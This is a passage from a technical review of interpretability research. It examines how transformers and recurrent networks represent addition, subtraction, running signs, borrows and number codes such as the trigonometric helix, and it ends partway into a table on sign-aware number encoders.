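Two of the three researchers behind the GRU study soon tried an intervention on verb agreement. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. They trained probes to predict the correct form, then used them to shift the network's state slightly towards it just after the subject of the sentence. The network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, so the probes had identified something it uses. The corresponding test for the running sign would push the state after "5 − (" towards plus and check whether the network then answers 10 instead of 0 to 5 − (2 + 3).

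### Running signs and brackets in transformers

Transformers can attend to earlier tokens, so storing a running sign is less necessary. At the last token, the model could gather the numbers and operators separately and compute all the signs at once.

Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) ran the transformer study closest to the GRU experiment, *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*. They trained a six-layer transformer on bracketed additions and subtractions and looked for directions in its hidden states that tracked the numbers in a − (b − c). One direction in the third layer had a correlation of 0.973 with b. In 617 − (555 − 602), scaling the state along this direction moved the answer from 664 to values between about 200 and 1,000, closely matching the effect of changing b itself. A direction in the fourth layer had a correlation of 0.81 with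 b, but scaling along it matched the effect of changing b far less closely. Because c always has a running sign of plus in a − (b − c), these experiments can't show whether the model represents that sign.

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, studied the pretrained model Llama-3.2-3B. A probe on the hidden state at an operator predicted with 100% accuracy whether that operation came first or second. In some examples, swapping part of the hidden states of two operators made the model calculate in the wrong order. But every expression combined a plus or minus with a multiplication or division, so none required one minus to reverse another.

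Other studies have tested whether transformers use the nesting depth of brackets, and their results appear to conflict. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close brackets of many types in the right order. Probes could read the nesting depth, but removing it from the hidden states had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, however, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. By contrast, Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, found that removing nesting depth reduced the share of fully correct sequences to nearly zero.

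The tasks probably explain the difference. Singh's models only had to decide which types of bracket could still be closed, which depends directly on whether each type's depth is above zero. Singh also removed the depth just before the output, where it is almost the answer. Sharma's models had to identify a particular earlier bracket, and depth doesn't reveal its type. Tracking the running sign is more like Sharma's task, because "5 − (" and "5 + (" have the same depth and differ only in the operator before the bracket.

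A model may represent an obvious intermediate value without using it in the calculation. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to convert a number N to another base B and give the digit at position D. A natural intermediate step is to calculate N/B^D, and a linear probe recovered this quotient almost perfectly at the token for D (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect). Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer tokens receive from that token with what they would receive in another prompt. If only N or B differed between the prompts, the answer never changed. If D differed, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The answer tokens were therefore taking only D from that token, not the quotient. A probe could also read much of the information before training. Hupkes and colleagues don't report a comparison with an untrained network for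 their GRU.

The best evidence that a transformer can track something like a running sign separately comes from a task other than arithmetic. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a few objects as they were repeatedly rearranged. Each swap of two objects switches the parity of the arrangement between even and odd, just as each minus in a right-branching expression flips the running sign. Using probes and activation patching, they found that some models compute the parity first and work out the rest of the arrangement separately, while others combine neighbouring rearrangements in ever larger groups. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, though an intermediate training task could make one or the other more likely. Two transformers trained on the same arithmetic might likewise differ in whether they store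 a running sign.

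## Small transformers trained to add and subtract

A large language model uses the same attention heads and MLPs for arithmetic as for everything else it has learned. A small transformer trained only on sums is much easier to analyze, because researchers can list nearly every component that affects its answers. Most work on such networks leaves out subtraction. For example, in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained theirs to add, multiply and divide, but skipped subtraction because it resembles addition.

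In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained small transformers on addition and subtraction. The 2026 revision covers 46 models, of which 16 learned only addition, 7 only subtraction and 23 both. All but one have two to four layers, and at about 10 million parameters they are roughly 800 times smaller than Llama-3-8B. Each model works with numbers of one fixed length, between 5 and 15 digits, and each digit is its own token. Answers to subtractions always start with a plus or minus sign. A three-digit model would complete "325 − 129 =" with +196 and "325 − 329 =" with −004.

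The models saw new problems at every training step, between 1 and 4 million in all. There are 10 billion possible five-digit additions, so a model can't have memorised more than a small fraction of them. But hard cases are rare among random problems. The longest chains of carries occur in only about three of every 10,000 ten-digit sums. Quirke and colleagues therefore altered 60% of the training problems to make long carries and borrows more common. Their early models also did worse when the answer was negative, as did the pretrained models of Jobanputra and colleagues. To produce more negative answers in training, Quirke and colleagues raised the digits of the second number. The early models also wrote −000000 instead of +000000 when subtracting a number from itself, so the share of six-digit training problems with this form was raised from 0.0001% to 0.6%.

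Quirke and colleagues count 29 models with an accuracy above 99.99%, but they seem to have applied a stricter threshold. In their error counts, 34 models made fewer than 100 errors per million problems, which is enough for 99.99%, and exactly 29 made fewer than ten on every operation they had learned. Those 29 are 13 of the 16 addition models, 14 of the 23 mixed models, and only 2 of the 7 subtraction models.

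### Carries and borrows from left to right

People add on paper from right to left, so each carry is ready when they need it, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, the first digit is 1 only because of a carry that starts in the units and runs through all five places, and the model has to work that out before it writes any digit. An earlier paper, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023), described a one-layer model that could handle a simple carry but not one that cascades through several places. A copy of that model, one of the 46, gets more than 1% of its sums wrong.

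The accurate models get round the problem by allowing a carry to be undecided. Write aₙ and bₙ for the digits of the two numbers in place n, counted from the right. Each pair of digits has one of three carry states:

- yes, if aₙ + bₙ is 10 or more
- maybe, if aₙ + bₙ is exactly 9
- no, if aₙ + bₙ is 8 or less

A pair that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. To resolve a "maybe", the model needs the resolved carry of the place to its right:

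resolved carry(n) = yes, if the state of n is yes, or if it is maybe and resolved carry(n − 1) is yes; otherwise no

In 44444 + 55556, the units digits add up to 10 and every other pair adds up to 9. The carry states from left to right are maybe, maybe, maybe, maybe, yes, and every maybe resolves to yes. Adding the carry from the right to each digit sum and keeping only the last digit then gives each digit of the answer.

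Subtraction works in the same way with borrows. The borrow state is yes if aₙ is smaller than bₙ, maybe if the two are equal, and no if aₙ is larger. A place with equal digits has to borrow only if the place to its right borrows from it, so the rule for resolving a "maybe" doesn't change. The models combine these states with three operations on a pair of digits:

digit sum = (aₙ + bₙ) mod 10
digit difference = (aₙ − bₙ) mod 10
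reversed difference = (bₙ − aₙ) mod 10

Here "mod 10" means adding or subtracting 10s until the result lies between 0 and 9, so 5 − 9 gives 6. The reversed difference is for problems with a negative answer, where the model has to subtract the first number from the second.

### Two subtractions by hand

In 325 − 129, the units have to borrow and the tens are undecided.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
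|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 5 and 9 |
| Borrow state | no | maybe | yes |
| Resolved borrow | no | yes | yes |
| Digit difference | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Minus the borrow from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The resolved borrow of the hundreds is no, meaning the hundreds column doesn't need to borrow from a thousands digit. The first number is therefore at least as large as the second, so the sign is a plus and the answer is +196.

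In 325 − 329, the hundreds and the tens are both undecided.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 5 and 9 |
| Borrow state | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Resolved borrow | yes | yes | yes |
| Reversed difference | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Minus the reversed borrow from the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This time, in 325 − 329, the hundreds digit has to borrow but has no digit to its left to borrow from, so the answer is negative. The model writes a minus sign and switches to the digits of 329 − 325, which needs no borrows, giving −004. If it had kept to the ordinary difference, it would have written 996, the result of borrowing from a thousands digit that isn't there.

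So carrying the borrow calculation through to the last place also gives the sign of the result, and no separate method is needed. The same rule works for two identical numbers, because every state is "maybe", so no borrow arrives and the sign is plus.

The evidence that the networks work this way is strongest for four models, the six- and eight-digit versions of the addition and mixed models. In these, Quirke and colleagues patched the resolved carry or borrow from one problem into another and checked that the answer digit changed as the algorithm predicts. For the other accurate models, they relied on an automated search for components that attend to the right digits and whose disabling damages the right part of the answer. The search found the same steps in every accurate model, though the heads that carried them out differed between models.

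The models also use some cruder evidence. In mixed models, the calculations at the first token affect the answer, though the model has processed only one digit by then. Quirke and colleagues suggest that a first digit of 8 or 9 makes a positive answer more likely and that the model uses this as a cue. The cue is sometimes wrong, so the rest of the network has to be able to override it.

### Choosing one of three answers

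A mixed model handles three kinds of problem: additions, subtractions with a positive answer and subtractions with a negative answer. The same pair of digits can give a different result in each. For example, if the first number has a 3 where the second has a 7, and there is no carry or borrow from the place to the right, the answer digit is 0 in an addition, 6 in a subtraction with a positive answer and 4 in a subtraction with a negative answer.

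In the six-digit mixed model that Quirke and colleagues mapped in most detail, some first-layer heads prepare the material for all three results at the same time. Other heads find out which one the problem needs. They attend to two tokens, the operator in the question and the sign at the start of the answer, which together settle the matter:

| Operator in the question | Sign already written | Result for each digit |
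|---|---|---|
| + | + | digit sum |
| − | + | digit difference |
| − | − | reversed difference |

One first-layer head attends to both tokens again for each of the last six digits. The same last-layer MLPs then combine the chosen result with the carry or borrow for all three kinds of problem.

The model therefore stores the result sign in its own output. Once it has written the minus sign of −004, it can read that token when producing later digits, without comparing the two numbers again. In the output, the sign is trivially separate from the numbers because it has its own token, as the operator does in the question.

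Changing the plus sign in "325 − 129 = +" to a minus and letting the model continue could test how far the digits depend on the written sign. If the model follows the algorithm, it should now compute 129 − 325 and write 804, the last three digits after borrowing from a missing thousands digit. If it writes 196, it must also have stored which number is larger somewhere other than in the written sign.

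It is less clear how the operator affects the model's choice of sign for the answer. The model writes the sign right after "=", a plus for 325 + 329 and a minus for 325 − 329. But at the equals sign, the map of the six-digit model shows first-layer heads only for carry and borrow states, and none that looks up the operator. Information about the operator may reach that position through the tokens of the second number, which come after the operator and can already contain that information. The map may also have missed a component. Quirke and colleagues say they have not worked out how the hidden states represent the operator and the sign, beyond their roles in the calculation.

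The blog post *2 digit subtraction* analyses another small network, which uses the written sign more simply. It is a one-layer transformer trained only on problems like 46 − 16 = +30, in which every number from 0 to 99 is a single token. After the network has written the sign, one of its four heads always attends to the larger number and another to the smaller. The larger number is the first if the sign is plus and the second if it is minus, so the two heads swap positions when the sign changes. The rest of the network can then subtract the smaller number from the larger, whichever came first. Forcing the two heads to attend only to these numbers and switching off the attention of the other two slightly lowered the loss, from 0.0181 to 0.0168.

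The sign controls which number goes where, so this network doesn't need a reversed difference. Its task was easier, though, because it involved no addition, and each number was a single token, so there were no digits to line up or borrows to pass on. Still, it shows that a transformer can learn to use a sign as a simple switch.

### Components the first map missed

The researchers mapped the nodes that affect each model's answers, where a node is one attention head or one MLP at one token position. They found these nodes by replacing a node's output with its average over many problems and checking for wrong answers. Quirke has published the models in *QuantaMaths*, along with a file for each that lists which node seems to perform which step.

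A map like this can leave out nodes that matter, even if every node on it matters. To check for missing nodes, Quirke and colleagues reversed the experiment, keeping only the nodes on the map and destroying the information in all the others. The addition map passed this test. The six-digit mixed model always got the sign right for all three kinds of problem, but it got some digits wrong in the subtractions.

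They take the correct signs to mean that the model still chose the right operation. This inference is a little too strong, because positive answers start with a plus in both addition and subtraction problems, so a correct plus doesn't rule out that the model mixed up the two operations.

The missing nodes were last-layer heads at the positions where the digits were wrong. They bring in the borrow from the digits to the right. Three heads do this, and disabling any one of them has almost no effect because the others compensate, so the first search missed them. Restoring about ten nodes raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94%. Restoring random nodes instead hardly helped until there were about 80 of them.

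The researchers then read the borrow from these heads' combined output without error. Patching the whole group changed the answer digit every time, while a matched control patch never did. In the eight-digit mixed model, a single head supplies most of the borrow information, and it attends to the region around the equals sign and the answer's sign instead of the digits. Two models can thus run the same algorithm but pass on the borrow in different ways. These tests used one training run per model, so nobody knows yet whether the difference comes from the length of the numbers or from chance.

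The repair matters for the question of separate components because counts of the nodes used for each operation come from the same kind of map. If several nodes share a function, these counts can miss all of them.

### Nodes that serve both operations

Quirke and colleagues initialized some of their mixed models by copying the weights of a trained addition model into part of a larger network. They then trained that network on both operations, with 80% subtractions. Most of the copied nodes became polysemantic, serving both operations. A node that had supplied the digit sum typically ended up supplying the digit difference and the reversed difference as well, and nodes for carries also came to handle borrows. If adding and subtracting required separate components, one would expect the copied nodes to keep doing only addition and new ones to learn subtraction.

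The table covers one mixed model, which uses 96 nodes, 48 of them copied from an addition model. The last column was calculated by subtraction.

| Kind of problem | All 96 nodes | The 48 copied nodes | The 48 other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

Of the 48 copied nodes, 42 serve addition and 40 serve subtraction with a positive answer, so at least 34 must serve both. An earlier version of the paper counts 39 copied nodes that serve two or three kinds of problem. The other nodes are used more for subtraction, with 30 serving subtractions with a positive answer and only 19 serving additions. The nodes are therefore somewhat specialised, but far less than the separate-components hypothesis would suggest. Quirke and colleagues find the same kind of sharing in mixed models that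 started from random weights, so it isn't just an effect of the copying. Researchers have also found heads in pretrained models that serve both operations.

The table rules out a network with one set of heads and MLPs for addition and another for subtraction, but it doesn't show whether the operations are separated within a single head or MLP. Some neurons in an MLP could work only on additions and others only on subtractions, and the table would still list that MLP as shared. The model also has to bring two digits to the same place to get either their sum or their difference, so a head that does this will be useful for every operation.

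In a further experiment, the researchers restored the copied weights in two models every 100 training steps, so that the old parts could not drift far from plain addition. The model with only its attention heads restored still learned to subtract, with 8 errors per million. The model with its MLPs restored too made 3,120 errors per million. These results hint that the heads fetch the same digits for both operations and the MLPs do the actual adding or subtracting. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the second model also had fewer heads per layer.

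Two of the six-digit models allow a fairly close test of whether a network that can add learns to subtract more easily. They have the same number of layers and heads and the same random seed. The one trained only on subtraction made 3,889 errors per million subtractions, while the one that started from an addition model made 5. However, the second model also trained for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000. Another subtraction-only model of the same size, with a different seed, made only 2 errors per million, so the seed can matter as much as starting from an addition model.

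Earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock and answers are never negative, had given mixed results. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. A new network learned subtraction faster when it was given frozen number vectors from a network that had learned addition. Vectors from a subtraction network likewise sped up learning addition. But when they froze the addition network's attention heads and MLPs and trained only the input and output vectors, the new network failed to learn subtraction. They infer that the two operations use similar vectors but quite different algorithms.

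The second half of that inference is weak. Frozen heads and MLPs from a network that had learned to subtract did not help with learning subtraction either, even though the algorithm is the same by definition, so the failure must have some other cause, at least in part. When Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, addition and subtraction showed the same patterns in its output scores. This is closer to what Quirke and colleagues saw in their mixed models, and suggests that separately trained networks may differ more than the two operations require.

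### The search for an operator direction

If most nodes prepare results for several operations, something has to select the right one. The simplest mechanism would be a single direction in the hidden state that represents the operator. The model would add or subtract depending on which way the state was moved along it. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar direction for the minus signs that Llama-3.3-70B writes in its working.

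Quirke and colleagues looked for such a direction in their six-digit mixed model, in the state that the last layer's MLPs receive. When they replaced the full state in a subtraction with one from an addition, the model wrote the correct digit of the sum in 96% of cases. So the last step is common to both operations, and its input determines which one it completes. They then changed the state along only one direction at a time, but none of the directions they tried switched any answer from the difference to the sum.

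The first of these results can't show that the operator is stored separately from the numbers. If the addition has the same two numbers as the subtraction, its state may already contain the digit of the sum, and the patch would work even if the operator and numbers were completely fused. The first result does help to interpret the second. In Phi-4, Agarwal and colleagues could reverse hardly any minus signs, because many layers write the sign again. Here, changing this state is enough to turn a subtraction into an addition, so the single direction's failure can't be explained by operator information reaching the answer some other way.

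In the same model, the carries and borrows each lie along a single direction, which makes them easier to locate than the choice of operation, which is spread over many dimensions. The cosine of two directions is 1 or −1 if they lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The borrow directions for positive and negative answers have a cosine of about 0.9, ignoring its sign, and the carry direction in additions is nearly perpendicular to them, at about 0.21. Quirke and colleagues sum up their findings as "Low-dimensional data, high-dimensional control", where the data are facts about the numbers, such as carries and borrows, and the control is the choice of operation.

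The 0.9 could arise because a − b and b − a can use the same comparison, which is a simpler explanation than the model having a general idea of subtraction. To write a digit of a − b, the model needs to know whether the digits to the right form a smaller number in a than in b. For b − a, it needs to know whether they form a larger one. Unless those digits are equal, one answer is the opposite of the other. Addition instead requires knowing whether the same digits add up to more than fits in their places. The cosines could therefore reflect only which of these facts the model needs, and not the operator.

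These results are evidence against one version of the signed-operand hypothesis. Replacing each digit of the second number with 9 minus that digit turns subtraction into addition. Then aₙ + (9 − bₙ) is 10 or more when aₙ is larger than bₙ, exactly 9 when they are equal, and 8 or less when aₙ is smaller. These are the three carry states, so a network that rewrote the second number this way could handle every subtraction with the machinery it uses for carries. We would then expect carries and borrows to share a direction, but in this model they don't, at least where the researchers measured them. The model also prepares sums and differences separately, which suggests that it doesn't turn the minus into part of the number.

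Whether the operator is stored separately from the numbers depends on where in the network one looks. A first-layer head that attends to the operator token reads the original vector for plus or minus. If it attends equally strongly in both cases, its output to the hidden state differs between plus and minus by one fixed vector, whatever the numbers are. The operator therefore has a single direction of its own at that point. This follows from how a transformer works and needs no experiment.

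By the last layer, the network may have mixed the operator with the digits, in which case no fixed vector could turn minus into plus. Switching from subtraction to addition changes the result digit from 5 to 9 for 7 and 2, but from 3 to 1 (the last digit of 11) for 7 and 4. If the state already contains even part of the result, the change needed depends on the numbers.

The failed search is therefore good evidence against a separate, one-dimensional operator just before the last MLPs, but hardly any evidence against one earlier in the model. A better test would swap the fixed vector in the output of the first-layer heads that read the operator, at every position where the model writes a digit, and check whether the answer to 325 − 129 changes to the sum, 454. There are also many possibilities between one direction and the full state. A group of ten or twenty directions might carry the choice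 of operation without affecting the numbers, and the operator would then still be separate, though not confined to a single direction.

Of the four hypotheses, the last, that there are no reusable variables, has the least support in these models. The same carry and borrow states work for problems the models have never seen, and patching them has the predicted effect. The separate-components hypothesis fails for whole heads and MLPs but could still hold for individual neurons. The remaining explanation is that the network looks up the operator as a separate token, prepares several results using mostly shared components, and combines the operator with the numbers somewhere before the end of the network.

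The selector result and the cosines come from one training run of one model, so even a second six-digit model might turn out differently. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large language models, which they describe as adding by different, hybrid circuits. Their answer format may also have encouraged this solution. Every subtraction answer starts with a plus or a minus, so the model can always look up the sign in the same place when it produces later digits. A pretrained model that answers 7 − 3 with just 4 has no sign token, so it has to determine the sign and the first digit in one step.

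## Do addition and subtraction use the same code for numbers?

The small mixed models of Quirke and colleagues used mostly the same components to add and subtract. Pretrained models could share components more easily if they encoded numbers the same way for both operations. The two numbers in a problem have to be considered separately. In "7 + 3" and "7 − 3", the 7 has the same hidden state because it comes before the operator, but the 3 comes after it, so its hidden state may already encode the operator.

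### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked out a detailed code for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, each a single token, and looked for regularities in the hidden states after the first layer. Some parts of the states repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another part grew almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their code describes a number a by nine quantities:

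a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 all lie at the same point, so this circle represents the last digit. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole code a helix, although it has four circles.

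To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they took a problem such as a′ + b and replaced the hidden state of a′ with the helix's approximation of the state for a. They then measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. For comparison, they repeated the test with the full state for a, and with an approximation by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions along which the states vary most. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

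| Task | Full state | Helix | PCA | Circles without the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 |

The helix kept 86% of the full state's effect in addition and 95% in subtraction, while PCA kept 73% and 83%. For addition, the appendix also reports that a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers worked on the other 20%, and that one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The helix also did well on addition in Pythia and Llama. The subtraction results come only from GPT-J, which solved 90% of the a − 23 problems and 81% of the addition problems. The patching experiments used only problems that the model could solve.

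GPT-J's prompts for a + b and a − 23 begin with the same words, so the state for a is the same in both. The subtraction result therefore shows that the later layers use the helical part of that state whether they add or subtract. The state is also the same in a × 1.5 and a // 5 (division without a remainder), but there PCA did better than the helix, by 6.65 to 5.16 for multiplication and 5.24 to 4.55 for division. Addition and subtraction thus seem to rely on much the same information about the first number, while multiplication and division seem to rely partly on other information.

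The a − 23 task can't show how the model represents the number being subtracted, because that number was always 23 and Kantamneni and Tegmark never patched it. They found that the helix also works for the second number in addition, but they report no such test for subtraction. In x − a = 0, the patched number follows a minus sign, and the helix kept only 68% of the effect. But the answer to that problem is a, so the model can solve it by copying a without subtracting.

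### What a minus must do to the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by turning one clock hand through the angle of the other. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last prompt token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that into an answer. If A and B are the angles of a and b on one of the circles, the combination could follow the usual rules of trigonometry:

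cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Subtracting b means turning the hand backwards by the same angle. The cosine of −B equals the cosine of B, but the sine has the opposite sign. With s = +1 for plus and s = −1 for minus, the rules become

cos(A + sB) = cos A cos B − s sin A sin B

sin(A + sB) = sin A cos B + s cos A sin B

and the linear term of the result is a + s·b. Going from a + b to a − b therefore leaves the cosines of b alone and flips its sines and its linear term. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so nothing changes on that circle, which fits the fact that a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd. Of the nine quantities, the minus has to reverse four: the linear term and the sines with periods 5, 10 and 100.

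Take the circle with period 10, where each unit is a turn of 36°, and let a = 7 and b = 3.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 252° | −0.3090 | −0.9511 |
| 3 | 108° | −0.3090 | 0.9511 |
| −3 | −108° | −0.3090 | −0.9511 |

For 7 + 3, the rules give a cosine of 0.0955 + 0.9045 = 1 and a sine of 0.2939 − 0.2939 = 0, so the hand points to 0, the last digit of 10. For 7 − 3, the same four products give a cosine of 0.0955 − 0.9045 = −0.8090 and a sine of 0.2939 + 0.2939 = 0.5878. The angle is 144°, or four steps of 36°, so the last digit is 4.

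The rows for 7 and −3 are identical because the two numbers differ by 10. On this circle, 7 − 3 and 7 + 7 give the same result, so the model needs the period of 100 or the linear term to tell 4 from 14.

Adding a fixed "minus" vector to the state for b couldn't flip the sine's sign, because the change needed depends on b. The sine would have to fall from 0.9511 to −0.9511 for 3, rise by the same amount for 7 and stay at zero for 5. The operator and the number therefore have to interact here too, but the interaction can be very simple, since addition and subtraction use the same products and differ only in two signs.

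A shared code for numbers would not decide between these hypotheses, because the network could start from the same helices under any of them. It could reverse the sines at the token for b, as the signed-operand hypothesis predicts. It could also leave b unchanged and use the operator to set the two signs when it combines the numbers at the last prompt token, which fits the separate-operator hypothesis. Or it could use different neurons for addition and subtraction.

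### Has anyone observed the flip?

Nobody seems to have demonstrated the flip in a language model. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric step even for addition. They found the helices of the two numbers going into GPT-J's middle MLPs and the helix of the sum coming out, but not the multiplications in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix of the sum explained less of the model's behaviour than in GPT-J, and they suspect Llama also uses other methods.

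Furuta and colleagues came closest to testing this in their work on modular arithmetic. They expected subtraction to follow the same trigonometric rules as addition with one sign changed, which would explain why the two operations showed the same patterns in the output scores of their jointly trained network. However, they measured only the strength of each frequency component, and a sine has the same strength as its negative. Their measurement therefore couldn't detect the sign change, or distinguish this method from any other that used the same frequencies at the same strengths.

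Their networks trained on a single operation fit the prediction less well. In the subtraction network, the connections from neurons to output scores favoured cosines, which a change of sign alone would not cause.

Researchers could look for the flip more directly by fitting a helix to the state for b in additions and then applying the same fit to subtractions. If the model applies the minus at that token, the sines and the linear term should change sign and the cosines should stay the same. If nothing changes, the model must apply the minus later, or in parts of the state that the helix doesn't cover.

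### Probes for values and digits

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, by Zhu, Dai and Sui, uses linear probes to read the logarithm of each number in two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. For subtractions with positive answers, worded "What is the result of a minus b?", the probes for a, b and the result behaved much as they did for addition. Since b comes after "minus" in these questions, probes can still read the size of a number when the model has already processed the word that marks it for subtraction.

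This doesn't show that the code is the same for both operations, because Zhu and colleagues trained new probes for the subtractions. If a minus reversed the linear part of b's representation, a new probe would learn the opposite weights and do just as well. Applying the addition probes to subtractions would distinguish these possibilities. Accurate readings would suggest a shared code, readings that fell as b rose would suggest a reversed one, and unrelated readings would suggest a different one. Zhu and colleagues don't report this test. They also intervened only on additions, where pushing Mistral's state along the probe's direction made the answer larger in up to 73% of cases.

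Probes that read a number's logarithm would need a different target for negative numbers like −75, which have no real logarithm. Their accuracy also depends on the setting. Yuchi and colleagues could read the logarithms of numbers in constructed questions almost perfectly from Mistral-7B (R² above 0.998), but R² fell to 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a different code, which represents each digit separately. They trained probes to place each digit on its own circle, with one circle for the 4 in 42 and another for the 2. The probes got all the digits of a number right 91% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases, and below 1% for probes that placed the whole number on a single circle.

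For the last digit, this is the same circle as the helix's circle with period 10. The codes differ for the tens. The helix's circle with period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own angle, 3.6° from the next, whereas a circle for the tens digit puts 40 to 49 at a single point. Subtraction therefore has to work differently. To compute 42 − 17 with period 100, a model can rotate directly from 42 back to 25. With separate digits, it gets 5 for the units and 3 for the tens, then has to borrow to reduce the 3 to 2. Quirke and colleagues found such borrows in their small transformers.

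Models may well use both kinds of code. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares the distances between the hidden states of different numbers. Differences in the numbers' logarithms explain 55 to 63% of the variation in these distances, and differences in digit count explain 8 to 15%. The paper concludes that size matters more than digit structure. But digit count is a crude measure of that structure. It wouldn't register the circles that Levy and Geva describe, which distinguish 42 from 47, because both numbers have two digits.

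Levy and Geva gave the models numbers without any operator, so their digit code is available before an operator appears, at least for the first number in a problem. Whether a number after a minus keeps this code is unknown, because their interventions used only problems of the form "x + 0 =". They rotated the code for one digit by half a circle, which should add 5 to that digit. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases and a close one in about half, whereas replacing the number at random would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The model therefore uses the circular code, but it probably represents digits in other ways too.

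They made the half turn by reversing both coordinates of the circle. Reversing only the sine would turn a 3 into a 7, and adding 7 changes the last digit in the same way as subtracting 3. Making this change to b in an addition problem would test whether the model's method of adding can also subtract, but not whether a minus sign in the prompt triggers the same change.

### Negative operands

The helix predicts that −75 and 25 lie at the same point on all four circles, because they differ by 100, and that only the linear term separates them. A model could instead give −75 the same points on the circles as 75 and mark the number as negative in some other part of the state. Probes could easily test which representation a model uses.

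There seems to be almost no research on this in current language models. No known study from 2025 or 2026 examines how a model encodes "−75" or handles the two minuses in 5 − (−3). The probes in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* predict only the sign of the result, not of an operand.

Models can calculate with negative numbers. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on positive and negative numbers with up to 15 significant digits and found addition and subtraction almost solved. These results don't show how the models represent the signs.

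The best evidence on representation comes from an older paper, *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which studied embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems used for words and numbers. A small network was given the vectors of five numbers between −50 and 50 and trained to pick the largest. It was 96% accurate with vectors from ELMo, which reads words letter by letter, and 94% accurate with those from BERT, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper also lists scores of 89% for two older sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe. These scores are hard to interpret because, according to the paper's text, neither set was tested on negative numbers, which their vocabularies lack.

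Wallace and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the numbers' values. For numbers between −50 and 50, the typical error was 2.89 for ELMo, 7.86 for BERT and 29.46 for random vectors. For numbers between 0 and 50, the errors were 1.20, 3.23 and 13.86. The errors roughly doubled when the range doubled, so negative numbers don't seem to have been particularly hard to read.

These errors are too small for a code that adds one part for the sign to another for the size. A linear probe on such a code can do little better than predict about 25 for every positive number and −25 for every negative one, with a typical error of nearly 15. The sign and the size must therefore have interacted to some extent in ELMo and BERT, so that the probe's output could fall as the size of a negative number increased.

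This may not require much learning, since ELMo's character filters can respond to a minus and a digit together. On positive numbers, a similar network with random, untrained filters did about as well as ELMo. Current language models usually receive the minus and the digits as separate tokens, so they have to combine them in their layers. The older results don't show whether current models combine them before starting to calculate.

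### Encoders with a separate sign

Some researchers have built the sign into the number code instead of looking for it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave language models an encoder that represents a number x as a sum of three parts:

code(x) = circles for |x| + a part for log₁₀(|x| + 1) + a sign vector

The circles have periods that are powers of ten. Because the first two parts depend only on the size of the number, 3 and −3 differ only in the sign vector. The encoder therefore adds a code for sign to a code for size, and negating a number doesn't flip the sign of any sines. A transformer that receives 7 + (−3) in this form still has to apply the sign to the 3.

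Barman and colleagues tested the encoder on adding numbers longer than those in training. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers, first with ordinary text, then with the encoder.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
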